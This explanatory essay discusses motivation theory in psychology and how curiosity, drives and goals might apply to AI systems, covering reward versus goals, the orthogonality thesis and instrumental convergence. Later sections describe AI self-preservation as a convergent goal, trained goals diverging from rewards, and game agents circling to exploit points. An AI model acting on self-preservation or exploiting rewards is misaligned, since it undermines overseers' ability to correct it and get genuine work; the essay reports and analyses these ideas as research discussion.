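# Motivation in non-human minds, and what curiosity and novelty-seeking would mean for the goals of AI

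## What is a motive, and what should a theory of motivation explain?

Motivation is whatever starts an agent's behaviour and steers it towards one outcome rather than another. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a rat, a robot or a computer program. Psychologists developed theories of motivation for humans and other animals, using terms such as hunger, fear, ambition and curiosity. Since the early 1990s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have built programs with simple motives of their own, including curiosity, and people now explain the behaviour of AI systems in the words they use for one another. It is an open question how far those words apply to AI systems, which did not evolve, have no body to feed and work quite differently from a brain.

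Murayama and Jach (2025) give a common definition of motivation from psychology in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*. Motivation energises behaviour, meaning that it starts an action, and directs it, meaning that it steers the action one way rather than another. A motive is a particular cause of this kind.

Suppose an agent finds a sealed box and opens it. Someone may have told it to, it may expect to find something useful inside, opening boxes may have earned it rewards in the past, or it may just want to know what is in there. An onlooker sees the same movement in every case, but the four explanations lead to different predictions about what the agent will do when it finds another box.

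### Goals, drives and rewards

A final goal, which some writers call a terminal goal, is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. If the agent opens the box to get a screwdriver, and wants the screwdriver to mend a radio, then opening the box and getting the screwdriver are both instrumental goals. "Someone told it to" is an incomplete explanation, because the agent may obey as a final goal or because disobeying has had bad consequences for it before. These two motives will lead it to act differently once disobeying no longer has those consequences.

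A drive is a standing tendency, built in or learned, that pushes an agent towards some kind of activity. A goal usually has an end point, such as getting a broken radio to work, whereas a drive keeps producing new goals. A curiosity drive is a drive to gain information whether or not the agent expects to use it. Much information-seeking is instead instrumental. For example, an agent might open a box to check for a bomb because it wants to stay safe.

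Reward is the term most likely to mislead. In everyday speech a reward is something its recipient likes. In machine learning it is a number that a training process gives to an agent's behaviour and uses to change the agent. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works this way, runs in a loop:

1. The agent receives an observation *s* and picks an action *a*. Its policy, written π(*a* | *s*), is the probability that it picks *a* when it observes *s*.
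2. The environment changes, and the training code returns a reward *r*.
3. After a run of such steps the code adds up the rewards that followed each action, usually counting later ones for less: *G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.
4. The code adjusts the agent's internal parameters θ so that actions with a high *G* become more probable, and the loop starts again.

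REINFORCE, one of the oldest algorithms of the family, updates the parameters θ by the rule θ ← θ + α · *G* · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*). The last factor is the direction of a small parameter change that would make the action more likely, and α scales the step. So if opening the box led to a *G* of 10, the update towards opening it is ten times as large as if *G* had been 1.

In this formula, reward multiplies a change to the agent. The agent does not have to know about the reward, represent it or want it. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner held a similar view of animals. According to Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019), in *A History of Human Motivation Theories*, he thought that animals repeat what earned reinforcement in the past, rather than act in order to get it. Some psychologists would not call a number of this sort a reward. André and Baumeister (2025), in *Motivation needs cognition but is not just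 about cognition*, argue that rewards are rewarding only because people want and like them. When applied to machines, then, "reward" has a technical meaning that does not imply liking.

The reward used in training can therefore differ from the goal an agent ends up with. Suppose every sealed box on a training course holds a key, and the agent earns its reward by picking up the key. An agent that seeks keys will score well. An agent that opens every box and picks up whatever is inside will score just as well, and so will one that looks for whatever its trainers reward. Training acts only on the scores, so it favors none of these agents over the others. They would behave differently if someone later put the keys on hooks and left the boxes empty.

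### Three meanings of "intrinsic"

Psychologists, machine-learning researchers and philosophers all use the word "intrinsic" about motives, and they use it for different things.

*Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), an account of the psychologist Edward Deci's work on rewards, describes behaviour as intrinsically motivated when people engage in it out of interest, enjoyment or curiosity. Behaviour that depends on a separate reward is extrinsically motivated. A child might open a box because opening boxes is fun, which is an intrinsic motive, or to get a biscuit, which is an extrinsic one.

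In machine learning, "intrinsic" describes where a reward comes from. The training code computes an intrinsic reward from the agent's own learning, predictions or options, while an extrinsic reward is for success at a task set from outside. If a programmer gives the agent one point whenever the contents of a box differ from the agent's prediction, that point is an intrinsic reward, whether or not the program experiences surprise.

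Philosophers use "intrinsic" in another sense. They say a thing has intrinsic value, or value as an end, if it is worth having for its own sake. Someone can believe that knowledge has intrinsic value without being curious about the box, because the belief is about what is worth having, not about what motivates anyone.

Each of the three can easily occur without the others. People enjoy crosswords without thinking the finished crossword is worth much. A doctor may care about her patients' health as an end but find most of the work tedious. An engineer who adds a bonus for surprise to a game-playing program generally does it to get a higher score, so the reward is intrinsic in the machine-learning sense but its purpose is wholly instrumental. Reading "intrinsically motivated" in a robotics paper as a finding that the robot enjoys itself, or that it now holds novelty as a final goal, confuses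 these meanings.

### How psychologists have explained human motives

Robert Woodworth brought the word "drive" into psychology early in the twentieth century, borrowing it from engineering, where it referred to the energy supply that sets a machine in motion. Clark Hull built the most systematic theory around it in 1943. In Ryan and colleagues' summary, Hull started from four physiological needs: food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. An unmet need produces a drive, which is a state of arousal (a narrower meaning than the one given above). Actions that lower the arousal become stronger habits. Things that regularly accompany relief, such as the sound of a food tin, also gain some power to reinforce behaviour, but they lose it unless real relief sometimes follows.

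On this theory, an animal with no unmet needs should sit still, and it should open a box only if it has learned to associate boxes with food, water, sex or safety. Several experiments contradicted this. In 1930 Henry Nissen observed that rats would cross an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar part of a maze, even though crossing raised their arousal and the theory predicts that it should have lowered it. Harry Harlow found in the 1940s that monkeys would work at puzzles, and his later experiment with R. A. Butler resembles the sealed-box case. A textbook figure taken from their 1954 paper (Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*) shows a monkey in dimly lit quarters peering through a door into the next room. Monkeys quickly learned to solve puzzles to get at that door. A toy train on the other side was a stronger incentive than a bowl of fruit, which is hard to explain with a theory that starts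 from needs such as food.

Daniel Berlyne mainly studied curiosity, the tendency of people and animals to explore without any clear reward. In 1960 he proposed that they look for a balance between the novel and the familiar, so an animal should have little interest in a box just like the last hundred, or in one it cannot make sense of at all. A follower of Skinner could answer that "intrinsic motivation" is only a label for behaviour whose reinforcement nobody has yet identified. No experiment could refute that claim, so it gives little help in predicting which boxes an animal will open.

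Other psychologists put expectations back into the account. Edward Tolman trained rats to run a maze efficiently and then shortened it; the rats ran into the wall, as they would if they were following a map of the old layout. He also showed that rats learn their surroundings without reinforcement but show what they know only once they have something to gain by it. Julian Rotter argued that behaviour depends on how strongly a person expects an outcome and how much the person values it, and that a change in expectation can change behaviour even when the history of rewards stays the same. The agent that opens the box because it expects a screwdriver fits this account. It should stop at once if it is convinced that the box is empty, whereas an agent running on past reinforcement would need many fruitless openings to lose the habit.

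Self-determination theory is the most influential modern theory of needs. Deci and Ryan (2000), in *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*, hold that people have three innate psychological needs: competence (being effective), autonomy (acting by their own choice) and relatedness (connection with other people). In Hull's drive theory, an organism rests until a deficit disturbs it, whereas Deci and Ryan think it is active by default. They also think it usually acts without aiming to satisfy its needs. Children, for example, do not play in order to feel competent, but their needs must be met for play, curiosity and similar activities to go well.

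Deci and Ryan's test for a psychological need follows from that comparison. Something counts as a need if people flourish with it and deteriorate without it. The test is workable for humans, and it gives the theory more content than a list of things people happen to want. But it also ties the theory to creatures that can flourish or sicken, and it does little to predict what such a creature will choose on a particular occasion.

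### Naming a behaviour and explaining it

Murayama and Jach think that much of this literature stops explaining too early. Their main example is the need for competence, a basic motivation to master one's environment, which psychologists invoke to explain why monkeys solve puzzles, why people study for years and why both explore. In their view, this identifies a pattern of behaviour and then names a matching motivation as its cause. They call that motivation a black box because how it produces the behaviour remains unknown. Saying that something inside the person generates the behaviour raises the same question about that thing, and so on without end.

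They grant that positing a need for competence is useful because it lets researchers predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed, and they do not call it circular. But they object that the analogy with hunger makes it feel like a finished explanation, which discourages people from looking for the mechanism.

Their alternative is to describe the computation. An agent notices a gap in its knowledge, such as not knowing what a box contains. It estimates how rewarding the missing information would be and, if the estimate is high enough, opens the box. Learning the contents is rewarding, which raises the value of similar information in future. The new knowledge also exposes new gaps. If the box held a key, for example, the agent does not know where the lock is. An agent built like this would go on exploring and learning as if it had a need for competence, although no part of the design represents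 such a need. On this view, the computation causes the behavior, and the need is a description that observers give to the whole pattern.

Murayama and Jach partly concede a weakness in their proposal. Their model still assumes that the agent seeks rewarding information, and a modeller can reproduce almost any behaviour by adding a bonus for it. Such a bonus would fully explain a program's behaviour, because the programmer can point to the line of code that adds it, but it would explain very little about a monkey's.

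In *Motivational constructs*, the philosopher Andrea Scarantino (2025) defends the older way of speaking, on which needs cause behaviour. He starts from the idea that A causes B if intervening on A is an effective way of changing B. Making an animal thirsty makes it drink more, and changing someone's need for competence changes how they explore. The need is therefore a real cause, whatever computation underlies it. If lower-level explanations ruled out higher-level causes, he adds, then brain processes would rule out Murayama and Jach's computations too, and eventually only subatomic physics would cause anything. Scarantino's own objection to the need for competence is that it covers too much. A student exploring possible degree subjects and a rat exploring a maze probably explore in ways that have little in common.

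Murayama and Jach reply that a successful intervention shows only that it worked, not why. If a teacher gives pupils more choice and they then study harder, the extra choice had an effect, but it is much harder to show that it did so by satisfying a "need for autonomy" and not by changing something else in the classroom.

Scarantino seems right that a motive can be a cause without being a basic one, since the argument against this would rule out most causes. Murayama and Jach's reply still counts against any motive defined too loosely for anyone to say what would count as changing it alone. On either view, the remedy is to define the motive precisely enough that someone could change it and see what happens.

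### What a theory has to do with the sealed box

A theory of motivation should therefore explain an act by identifying what in the agent produced it, predict what the agent will do next, and show what would change the behavior. The four explanations of the opened box differ on all three points.

| Why the agent opened the box | What to expect at the next box | What would change the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
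| Someone told it to | It waits for an instruction | A different instruction |
| It expects something useful | It opens boxes likely to hold what it needs and passes over the rest | Good evidence that the box is empty, or the same item from elsewhere |
| Opening boxes earned reward in training | It opens anything that resembles the training boxes, even one it could tell was empty | More training, in which opening earns nothing |
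| It wants to know what is inside | It opens unfamiliar boxes of no practical use and ignores one with a glass lid | Telling it the contents |

The glass lid distinguishes a curious agent from one with a trained habit. Both will open a box that holds nothing of use to them, but only the agent with the habit will still open it when the contents are already visible. Telling a curious agent what is in the box is easy and stops the behavior immediately, but it does nothing to a habit. If a program's parameters no longer change after training, its habit also will not fade with disappointment the way a rat's would.

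Real agents may well have several of these motives at once, in which case it is useful to measure how many useless boxes the agent will open and what it will give up or endure to open them. Nissen's electrified grid was a crude test of the latter, and his rats crossed it despite the shocks.

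## Why might human motives not carry over to a mind built differently?

Psychologists drew their lists of motives from humans, monkeys and rats. These animals share ancestors, have similar brains and need many of the same things, so it is reasonable to guess that a motive found in one species also exists in another. AI systems are not related to people in this way, so anyone who expects one to fear death or crave status needs some other reason.

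People who doubt that human motives carry over to an AI system may be making any of three claims:

- Its goals are different. The system wants things, as people do, but it wants other things. It might open a sealed box because it is trying to count every object in the building.
- Its mechanisms are different. Whatever makes the system act does not work like hunger, fear or human curiosity, even where the behaviour looks the same. It might open the box because it has calculated that the contents could affect its plans, with nothing like an itch to know.
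- It has no beliefs or desires. The system opens the box, but nothing inside it plays the part that "there may be a key in there" and "I want the key" play in a person.

Less of ordinary psychology applies under each claim than under the one above it. If only the goals differ, an observer can still reason that the system wants *X*, thinks *Y* will achieve *X*, and will therefore do *Y*. If the mechanisms differ too, that reasoning still works, but facts about human drives, such as hunger fading after a meal, no longer help. If the system has no beliefs or desires, the reasoning may not apply.

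### Drives that solve an animal's problems

Sloman (1984), in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, proposed studying a space of possible minds with different designs and abilities, instead of looking for a single line between things that have minds and things that do not. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, places all human minds in a small cluster within such a space. He writes that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us only because we measure them against other humans, and that under a microscope their brains would show the same layers of cortex and the same types of neuron.

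Judging everything by that cluster leads people to project their own motives onto other things. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) gives the example of old science-fiction magazine covers, which sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist apparently thought of attractiveness as a property of the woman, and did not ask why a giant insect that evolved separately would respond to it.

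Even so, Bostrom thinks that an alien could be more like us than an AI. The alien evolved, so it would not be surprising if it cared about food, temperature, injury, predators and its young. If it belonged to a social species, it might also resent free-riders and worry about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to calculate the digits of pi for ever. The argument runs:

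1. Humans have drives for food, safety, status and offspring because those drives helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce.
2. An artificial mind does not come from that process and need not face those problems.
3. Unless something else gives it such drives, it will not have them.
4. So an artificial mind need not share human drives.

A mind built differently need not have human-like motives, but it could still acquire them in several ways. Bostrom notes that a digital copy of a particular person's brain might inherit that person's motives. A system might also pick up such motives by learning from text that people wrote. Even without a survival instinct, a system might protect itself because it could not reach its goal if someone destroyed it.

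The argument mainly supports the claim that goals may differ. It doesn't support general claims about what AI systems want, including sceptical ones. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* points out that people tend to imagine AIs as a foreign tribe with peculiar customs, although "artificial intelligence" covers every possible design outside the human cluster. The answers to most questions about what "AI" would do therefore depend on the design. A single counterexample would refute the claim that no AI will be curious, just as it would refute the claim that every AI will be.

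### Could a very intelligent mind have any goal at all?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. If the thesis is right, a sufficiently intelligent mind would not necessarily arrive at sensible goals by thinking about them.

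A textbook model of a rational agent shows why the two might come apart. The agent scores each possible action *a* by

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, and then picks the action with the highest score. P(*o* | *a*) is the agent's estimate of how likely each outcome is if it takes the action, and U(*o*) is how much it values that outcome. Getting better at prediction improves P and leaves U alone. If a programmer replaces a U that counts cured patients with one that counts paperclips, the agent will plan just as well as before, for paperclips.

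In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong notes that the orthogonality thesis would be trivially true of any AI with a separate, replaceable utility function, but that neural networks, evolved programs and humans have no such function. He offers a more general argument for these cases. If the thesis were false, there would be some goal *G* that no efficient real-world agent could have. No training could then produce such an agent, and a human society with a million years and huge resources could neither build one nor pursue *G* effectively itself, however much it wanted to. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, and the last hard to reconcile with what we know of human nature.

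Bostrom's thesis has a precedent in David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, knowledge alone could not give a mind a new goal. Bostrom draws support from this view, but his thesis does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent could have other desires strong enough to override them, or could be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

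Both writers qualify the thesis. Bostrom grants that a very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated motives, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to check. He claims that highly intelligent agents with almost any other final goal can exist, but he does not regard even this as proved for agents that people could build. For those, he defends a weaker claim, that high intelligence constrains an agent's final goals very little.

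#### The objection from moral truth

Some philosophers reply that a superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human, would work out what is right and then do it. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, reconstructs an argument of this kind from Olle Häggström:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. These truths are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it.
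4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the premise that there are objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards the premise that links judgement to motivation, which philosophers call internalism, so at most about 41% can accept the whole argument.

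Dung replies that internalists hold only that a judgement that does not motivate is not a moral one. They accept that a professor of moral philosophy could give excellent ethical advice and be entirely unmoved by it, but deny that she would be making genuine moral judgements. Likewise, if a superintelligence calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies that its statement was not a sincere moral judgement. This implication does not limit how intelligent the system can be or protect anyone from it.

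Another objection, from Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, is that humans can ask whether their goals are worthwhile, so a superintelligence should be able to as well, and it would see that making paperclips is not. Dung agrees that it would have this ability but doubts that it would have a motive to use it. Giving up the goal of making paperclips is usually a bad idea by the standard of that goal, since it leads to fewer paperclips.

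Humans do seem to revise their final goals, and Dung offers two answers. One is to count only basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, as final goals in humans, since reasoning does not remove the need to breathe. This narrows the term a good deal, because most people would say that serving a cause or a religion can be a final goal, and people do give those up. His other answer is that humans may differ from AI systems here. That is possible, but it depends on how the systems work, not on how we define a final goal.

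The objections therefore do not refute the thesis as a claim about what could exist. It supports the view that an AI could have goals very different from ours, however intelligent it is. It does not establish what mechanisms would motivate the AI, since an agent could pursue paperclips with something just like human longing.

### Acting curious and being curious

Nate Soares, a writer on AI risk, distinguishes three meanings of "curiosity" in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. It can mean something people value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave them because it produced useful behaviour, or the behaviour itself of noticing a surprise, attending to it and investigating until it makes sense. He argues that people confuse these meanings when they say, as they often do, that an AI would have to be curious because nothing can learn without curiosity.

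Soares accepts that a capable AI would need to behave curiously, since it cannot achieve difficult things in a world it does not understand. But he denies that this requires a drive to be curious or valuing curiosity, because other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. He draws a parallel with survival, using the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee that has to avoid being hit by a truck. A fear of death would keep it out of the road, but so would working out that it cannot fetch the coffee if it is wrecked, and rejecting every plan that gets it hit.

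An agent could investigate a sealed box because it has worked out that the contents might matter to its plans. Researchers call the expected benefit of such an investigation the value of information.

Soares's argument supports the claim that mechanisms may differ, and it removes one reason for expecting an AI to share a particular human goal. It doesn't show that an AI will lack that goal, and Soares says explicitly that an AI might develop something like a human drive. A reader of his post predicted that powerful minds will have curiosity drives by default. This reader wrote that a superintelligence could plan its way to the right investigations, but something has to get it to that point. A drive to explore gives a learning system extra signals to learn from long before it is good at planning. The objection is fair because Soares describes how a finished mind could work, while the reader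 is asking how it would come about.

### The robot cat

In another comment under the post, the essayist Gwern argues that play and curiosity are solutions to constraints that animals live under and that many machines could escape. He also published the comment on his own site as *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*.

Kittens play because they have to learn to hunt, and an adult that hunted clumsily would starve. Nobody can copy an adult cat's trained brain into a kitten, and a cat's genome cannot hold everything an adult has learned, so each generation starts again almost from nothing. A robot cat does not need to play, because its skill is stored in the numerical weights of a neural network, which its makers can copy into every new body. The copy only has to adjust to small differences between bodies, and Gwern points to robots trained in varied simulations that adapt to real hardware within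 seconds.

In his view, curiosity is useful only under certain conditions. An agent's surroundings must contain things that neither evolution nor habit has prepared it for, but must not be so unpredictable that learning is pointless. The agent must be able to remember and use what it learns, and it must live long enough for the benefits of learning to outweigh the effort. This would explain why plants are never curious and why the young are more curious than the old. He argues that curiosity does not emerge if any of these conditions is missing.

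Machines that pool their experience can also explore in ways no animal can. Suppose a thousand robots share one model of the world, which gives a 70% chance that a key is in the blue box and a 30% chance that it is in the red one. Under a method called posterior sampling, each robot picks one box at random with those odds and acts as though it were certain the key is there. About 700 robots go straight to the blue box and about 300 to the red. The shared model then learns from all the results, so the group explores efficiently even though no robot looks around or weighs the alternatives.

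This partly answers the reader who asked how a planner could arise without a curiosity drive. It might learn from human data, simulations or the experience of a large fleet. But Gwern's argument is conditional, and an AI agent would meet all his conditions for curiosity if it worked alone for a long time in an unfamiliar place, remembered what it found and could benefit from it. On his account, such an agent would learn to be curious if that earned more reward. He also assumes that training keeps useful abilities and leaves out useless ones. But training can favour several designs equally, as it did with the key-seeker and the box-opener, so a useless tendency might still develop alongside a useful one.

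### Motives without an expected reward

Soares and Gwern both describe agents that act because doing so serves some further purpose. Sloman (2009), in *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation*, challenges the assumption that a motive must always work like this. Many theories hold that an agent acquires a new motive only because it expects something rewarding from it. Sloman argues that an agent's architecture, the way its parts fit together, can produce motives with no such expectation:

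1. A mechanism can detect some condition and respond by adding a goal to those the agent already has.
2. The rest of the agent can then plan and act to achieve that goal, as it would for any other.
3. Nothing in this process has to predict a reward or compare one with another.
4. So an agent can have a motive without expecting any reward from acting on it.

Sloman's mechanism is like a reflex, except that it triggers a goal instead of a movement. For example, an agent might have the built-in rule "on seeing a closed box, adopt the goal of opening it". If the lid is stuck, the agent will look for a crowbar, which a simple reflex could not make it do. If asked what it hoped to gain, it could only say that it wanted the box open. Evolution could preserve such a mechanism because ancestors that had it learned useful things, even though they neither knew nor cared about that benefit.

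Unlike the curious agent that Murayama and Jach describe, Sloman's kind of agent does not estimate how rewarding missing information would be. The rule above would make it want a box open even if it could already see the contents through a glass lid.

Reinforcement learning could in principle produce motives of this kind, with training playing the role that evolution plays in animals. The trained system might pursue goals that were rewarded during training without representing any reward.

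Sloman's earlier paper *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* (2002) connects the words people use for minds with the architecture of those minds. It distinguishes three layers of processing. Reactive mechanisms respond automatically to triggers. Deliberative mechanisms consider possible futures and form plans. What Sloman calls meta-management, the layer that evolved most recently, monitors and partly redirects the other two. Some animals may have only the reactive layer, and many human concepts make no sense when applied to them. For instance, being swept away by an emotion involves meta-management partly losing control of attention, so a creature without that layer cannot be swept away. Sloman also writes that awareness in a flea is very different from awareness in the chimpanzee it bites.

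Sloman's work gives the strongest support for the claim that mechanisms may differ. It also shows that a difference in mechanism can affect which psychological descriptions fit a system and how well they fit.

### Could a mind have no beliefs or desires?

The most radical of the three claims has the least support. Bostrom briefly suggests that someone might build a very intelligent system so alien that nothing in it clearly plays the role of human beliefs and desires. He does not describe such a system, and he needs only its possibility, as one more way the orthogonality thesis could be true if Hume was wrong. Dung mentions an argument by Patrick Butlin that systems trained purely by supervised learning, which means learning to reproduce correct answers, cannot have goals. If Butlin is right, some existing AI systems may lack desires because of how they were trained, but this would not show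 that a very capable agent could do without them.

It is also unclear what would establish the claim. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, wrote in *Notes on Cognitive Theories of Motivation* (1989) that whether to classify certain things as beliefs can be a matter of convenience. He was considering how to design a program to behave rationally. If he is right, two people could agree completely about how a system works and still disagree about whether it has beliefs.

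Armstrong's working definition of a goal leads to a similar difficulty. He says an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so a system that ends up making ice cream whatever happens has ice cream as a goal. Because this definition depends only on behaviour, a system could meet it without any part that stores a desire for ice cream, and an onlooker could still predict what the system will do by assuming that it wants ice cream.

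Sloman expects better theories of mental architecture to extend and refine existing concepts without eliminating them. He compares this to chemistry, where chemists kept talking about iron and carbon after physicists discovered the structure of the atom, and added new concepts such as isotopes. He warns that the comparison is only partial, because there is one physical world but many kinds of mind, and each kind may need its own family of concepts. "Desire" might then survive as a loose general term, with more exact terms for particular systems.

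### From possible minds to trained ones

None of this settles what the AI systems people actually build will want. Human minds fill only a tiny part of the space of possible minds, but that would make an AI almost certain to be nothing like us only if developers picked minds at random. A commenter called wedrifid argued in a LessWrong discussion of the design space of minds that people choose a design deliberately, or miss one they were aiming at, so the share of the space that a kind of mind takes up tells us almost nothing about how likely anyone is to build it. Similarly, almost no printed books are gibberish, even though almost all possible strings of letters are.

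In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treats minds as software and concludes that there are infinitely many. The programs in an infinite list cannot all have the same probability, because the probabilities must add up to one. "Most possible minds" therefore has no definite meaning until someone says how to weight the minds, and the weights that matter for prediction come from how developers build AI systems.

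Armstrong accepts that the first human-level AIs will come from particular teams using particular methods, and that these teams will probably aim for a narrow range of the possible goals. For them, he says, the orthogonality thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Bostrom adds that his thesis does not imply it would be easy to give a superintelligence any goal one likes.

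Current methods may also produce minds that start closer to humans than the vast space of possible minds suggests. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that developers are building "ghosts" instead of animals, because they train models to imitate humans and the data humans put on the internet. In *The space of minds*, Karpathy contrasts this with the pressures that gave animals strong drives for power, status and reproduction, and ready-made responses such as fear and disgust. Imitation might give a model only the outward signs of those drives, or something closer to the drives themselves, and we can't tell which from the arguments about possible minds.

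An AI can be unlike a human without being a simple machine. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, warns against both comparisons and expects AIs to work in some new and strange way. It also predicts that they are more likely to be indifferent to people than to hate them. The arguments from origin and orthogonality show that such indifference is possible, but its likelihood depends on how training shapes goals.

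The philosopher Peter Railton, by contrast, suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. He bases this partly on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, an AI that became good at solving problems in general during training would tend to become sensitive to morality too. Dung notes that this is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because Railton does not say that an intelligent mind without morality is impossible.

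Dung doubts that sensitivity to morality would bring moral goals with it, and cites reinforcement learning as evidence that skill and goals are independent. Programmers can train a system to be excellent at maximising almost any reward, even a pointless one. Some game-playing programs, for example, have learned to circle endlessly because it earned points. This shows that great skill can go with a pointless reward, but it is weaker evidence about final goals, since an agent's goal can differ from the reward that trained it. The evidence also comes mostly from narrow tasks, and Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world problems under just any reward. If only certain rewards can produce such broad abilities, the goals of very capable systems will vary less in practice than the orthogonality thesis allows.

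## Which motives would almost any goal-seeking mind share?

Minds with quite different goals may still face some of the same problems. Their time and attention are limited, they need tools and materials, and something could stop them before they finish. Some researchers argue that problems like these would lead almost any mind that pursues goals to have certain motives, or at least certain patterns of behaviour. One argument is about how such a mind has to be built, and another is about what it would have reason to do.

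### Why a busy mind needs interrupting

The argument about design comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research. *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967) starts from the problem-solving programs of its time. Most of them worked towards a single goal by breaking it into smaller ones, so every step served that goal. To walk to a certain block, such a program would walk the length of one block, cross an intersection and check whether it had arrived. People, by contrast, break off what they are doing when they notice a sudden movement or get hungry. They can also pursue several goals at once, as when a speaker tries both to inform an audience and to impress it.

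Simon asked how a system that can attend to only a few things at once could handle several goals. It could put them in a queue, so that a new goal waits until work on the current one ends. The system stops working on a goal when it reaches it, gets a good enough result, has spent too long on it or has tried every method it has. A queue works if the goals together take up a small share of the available time and each one arises well before it becomes critical. Hunger, for instance, starts long before starvation, so a person can finish a conversation before looking for food.

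But some things can't wait. Suppose a robot has an hour's work left opening sealed boxes when one of them catches fire. In a queue, "get away from the fire" would come up in an hour. Simon concluded that a system in a world like this needs an interrupt mechanism, which has to do two things:

1. It checks all the time, or nearly so, for conditions that call for a change of plan.
2. When it finds one, it stops the current activity and starts a more urgent one. The system may go back to the old activity later or drop it.

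The trigger for an interruption can also be internal. In Simon's sketch, a bodily need grows the longer it goes unmet, and it interrupts whatever the organism is doing once it crosses a threshold. The less of something the body can store, the faster the need for it grows.

Simon thought that this mechanism accounts for much of human emotion. A sudden bang replaces a person's current goals with new ones, arouses the body and produces a feeling. His theory deals mainly with the change of goals. It explains why emotion tends to fade with practice. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, which a skilled cyclist rarely needs to do. It also explains why people get so emotional around one another, since other people are the most active, unpredictable and important part of their surroundings.

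The theory allows for some curiosity. Simon held that an organism can learn about anything that catches its attention, even without a reward, but that things unconnected to reward will mostly catch its attention when nothing more pressing does. This fits Tolman's finding that rats learn their surroundings without reinforcement, and it predicts that very hungry rats will learn less about the parts of a maze unrelated to food.

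### Would robots have emotions?

Simon said his subject was human behaviour, not the capabilities of computers. Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, applied similar reasoning to machines. They describe emotions as processes in which motives, beliefs and perceptions interact. Something that fulfils or violates one motive, or triggers a mechanism that generates a new one, can disturb processes that other motives have already started.

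*What Are Emotion Theories About?* (Sloman, 2004) restates their argument. A robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world needs mechanisms that detect urgent conditions and override its slower thinking. These mechanisms must be fast, which makes them relatively stupid, so they will sometimes interfere with sensible decisions. Any robot that has them could therefore get into states in which one process disrupts another, as happens in people we describe as emotional.

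Many readers took the paper to show that intelligence requires emotions, which Sloman calls a misreading. The robot needs the mechanism, which can produce emotional states as a side effect. A car that can go fast enough to be useful can also skid, but nobody needs to skid in order to drive. Sloman finds the same mistake in an argument by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who pointed out that damage to the frontal lobes impairs both intelligence and emotion. Both could depend on a common mechanism without either depending on the other.

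Simon's argument therefore establishes that a mind must perform a certain function, but not that it must feel anything to do so. A phone that interrupts a film to warn about its battery meets both of his requirements, and nobody takes this as evidence that the phone has feelings. Even in animals, feelings may not be what causes motivated behavior. In *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation*, Suri describes how *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, becomes more willing to cross an unpleasant barrier to reach food when it is hungry. Nissen's rats behaved similarly at the electrified grid. Suri doubts that the worm has anything like the rich feeling of motivation that people report, and suggests that in humans, too, a deeper process may produce both the feeling and the action.

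The job also doesn't determine which events should set off the alarm. A robot might need to react to fire and a low battery but not to insults. In *Genes, affect, and reason*, Moss (2016) discusses another job that many people assign to emotion in robots, which is to narrow the options so that the robot doesn't have to consider every possible action. He warns that adding human-like emotion for this purpose would not be straightforward, because emotion in organisms is part of an evolved biological system that goes back to the movements of single cells.

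The need for interrupts also depends on the circumstances. A program that checks proofs on a secure server, with no deadline and nothing else to do, could work through a queue without them.

### Goals that help with almost any other goal

The second argument starts from goals instead of limits on attention. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro predicted that AI systems able to improve themselves would show the same few tendencies whatever their designers wanted from them. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) lists four: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) calls them drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. It adds that such systems would try to understand how they work and to make their goals precise. Omohundro's company, Self-Aware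 Systems, published a version of the argument, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), which explains the last point with a program meant to play both chess and checkers. The program has to decide which to play and how to weigh one against the other, and a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, would settle that.

Bostrom developed the idea into what he calls the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list has five entries, which apply even to an agent whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi:

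- Self-preservation. If the agent still exists tomorrow, it can calculate more digits.
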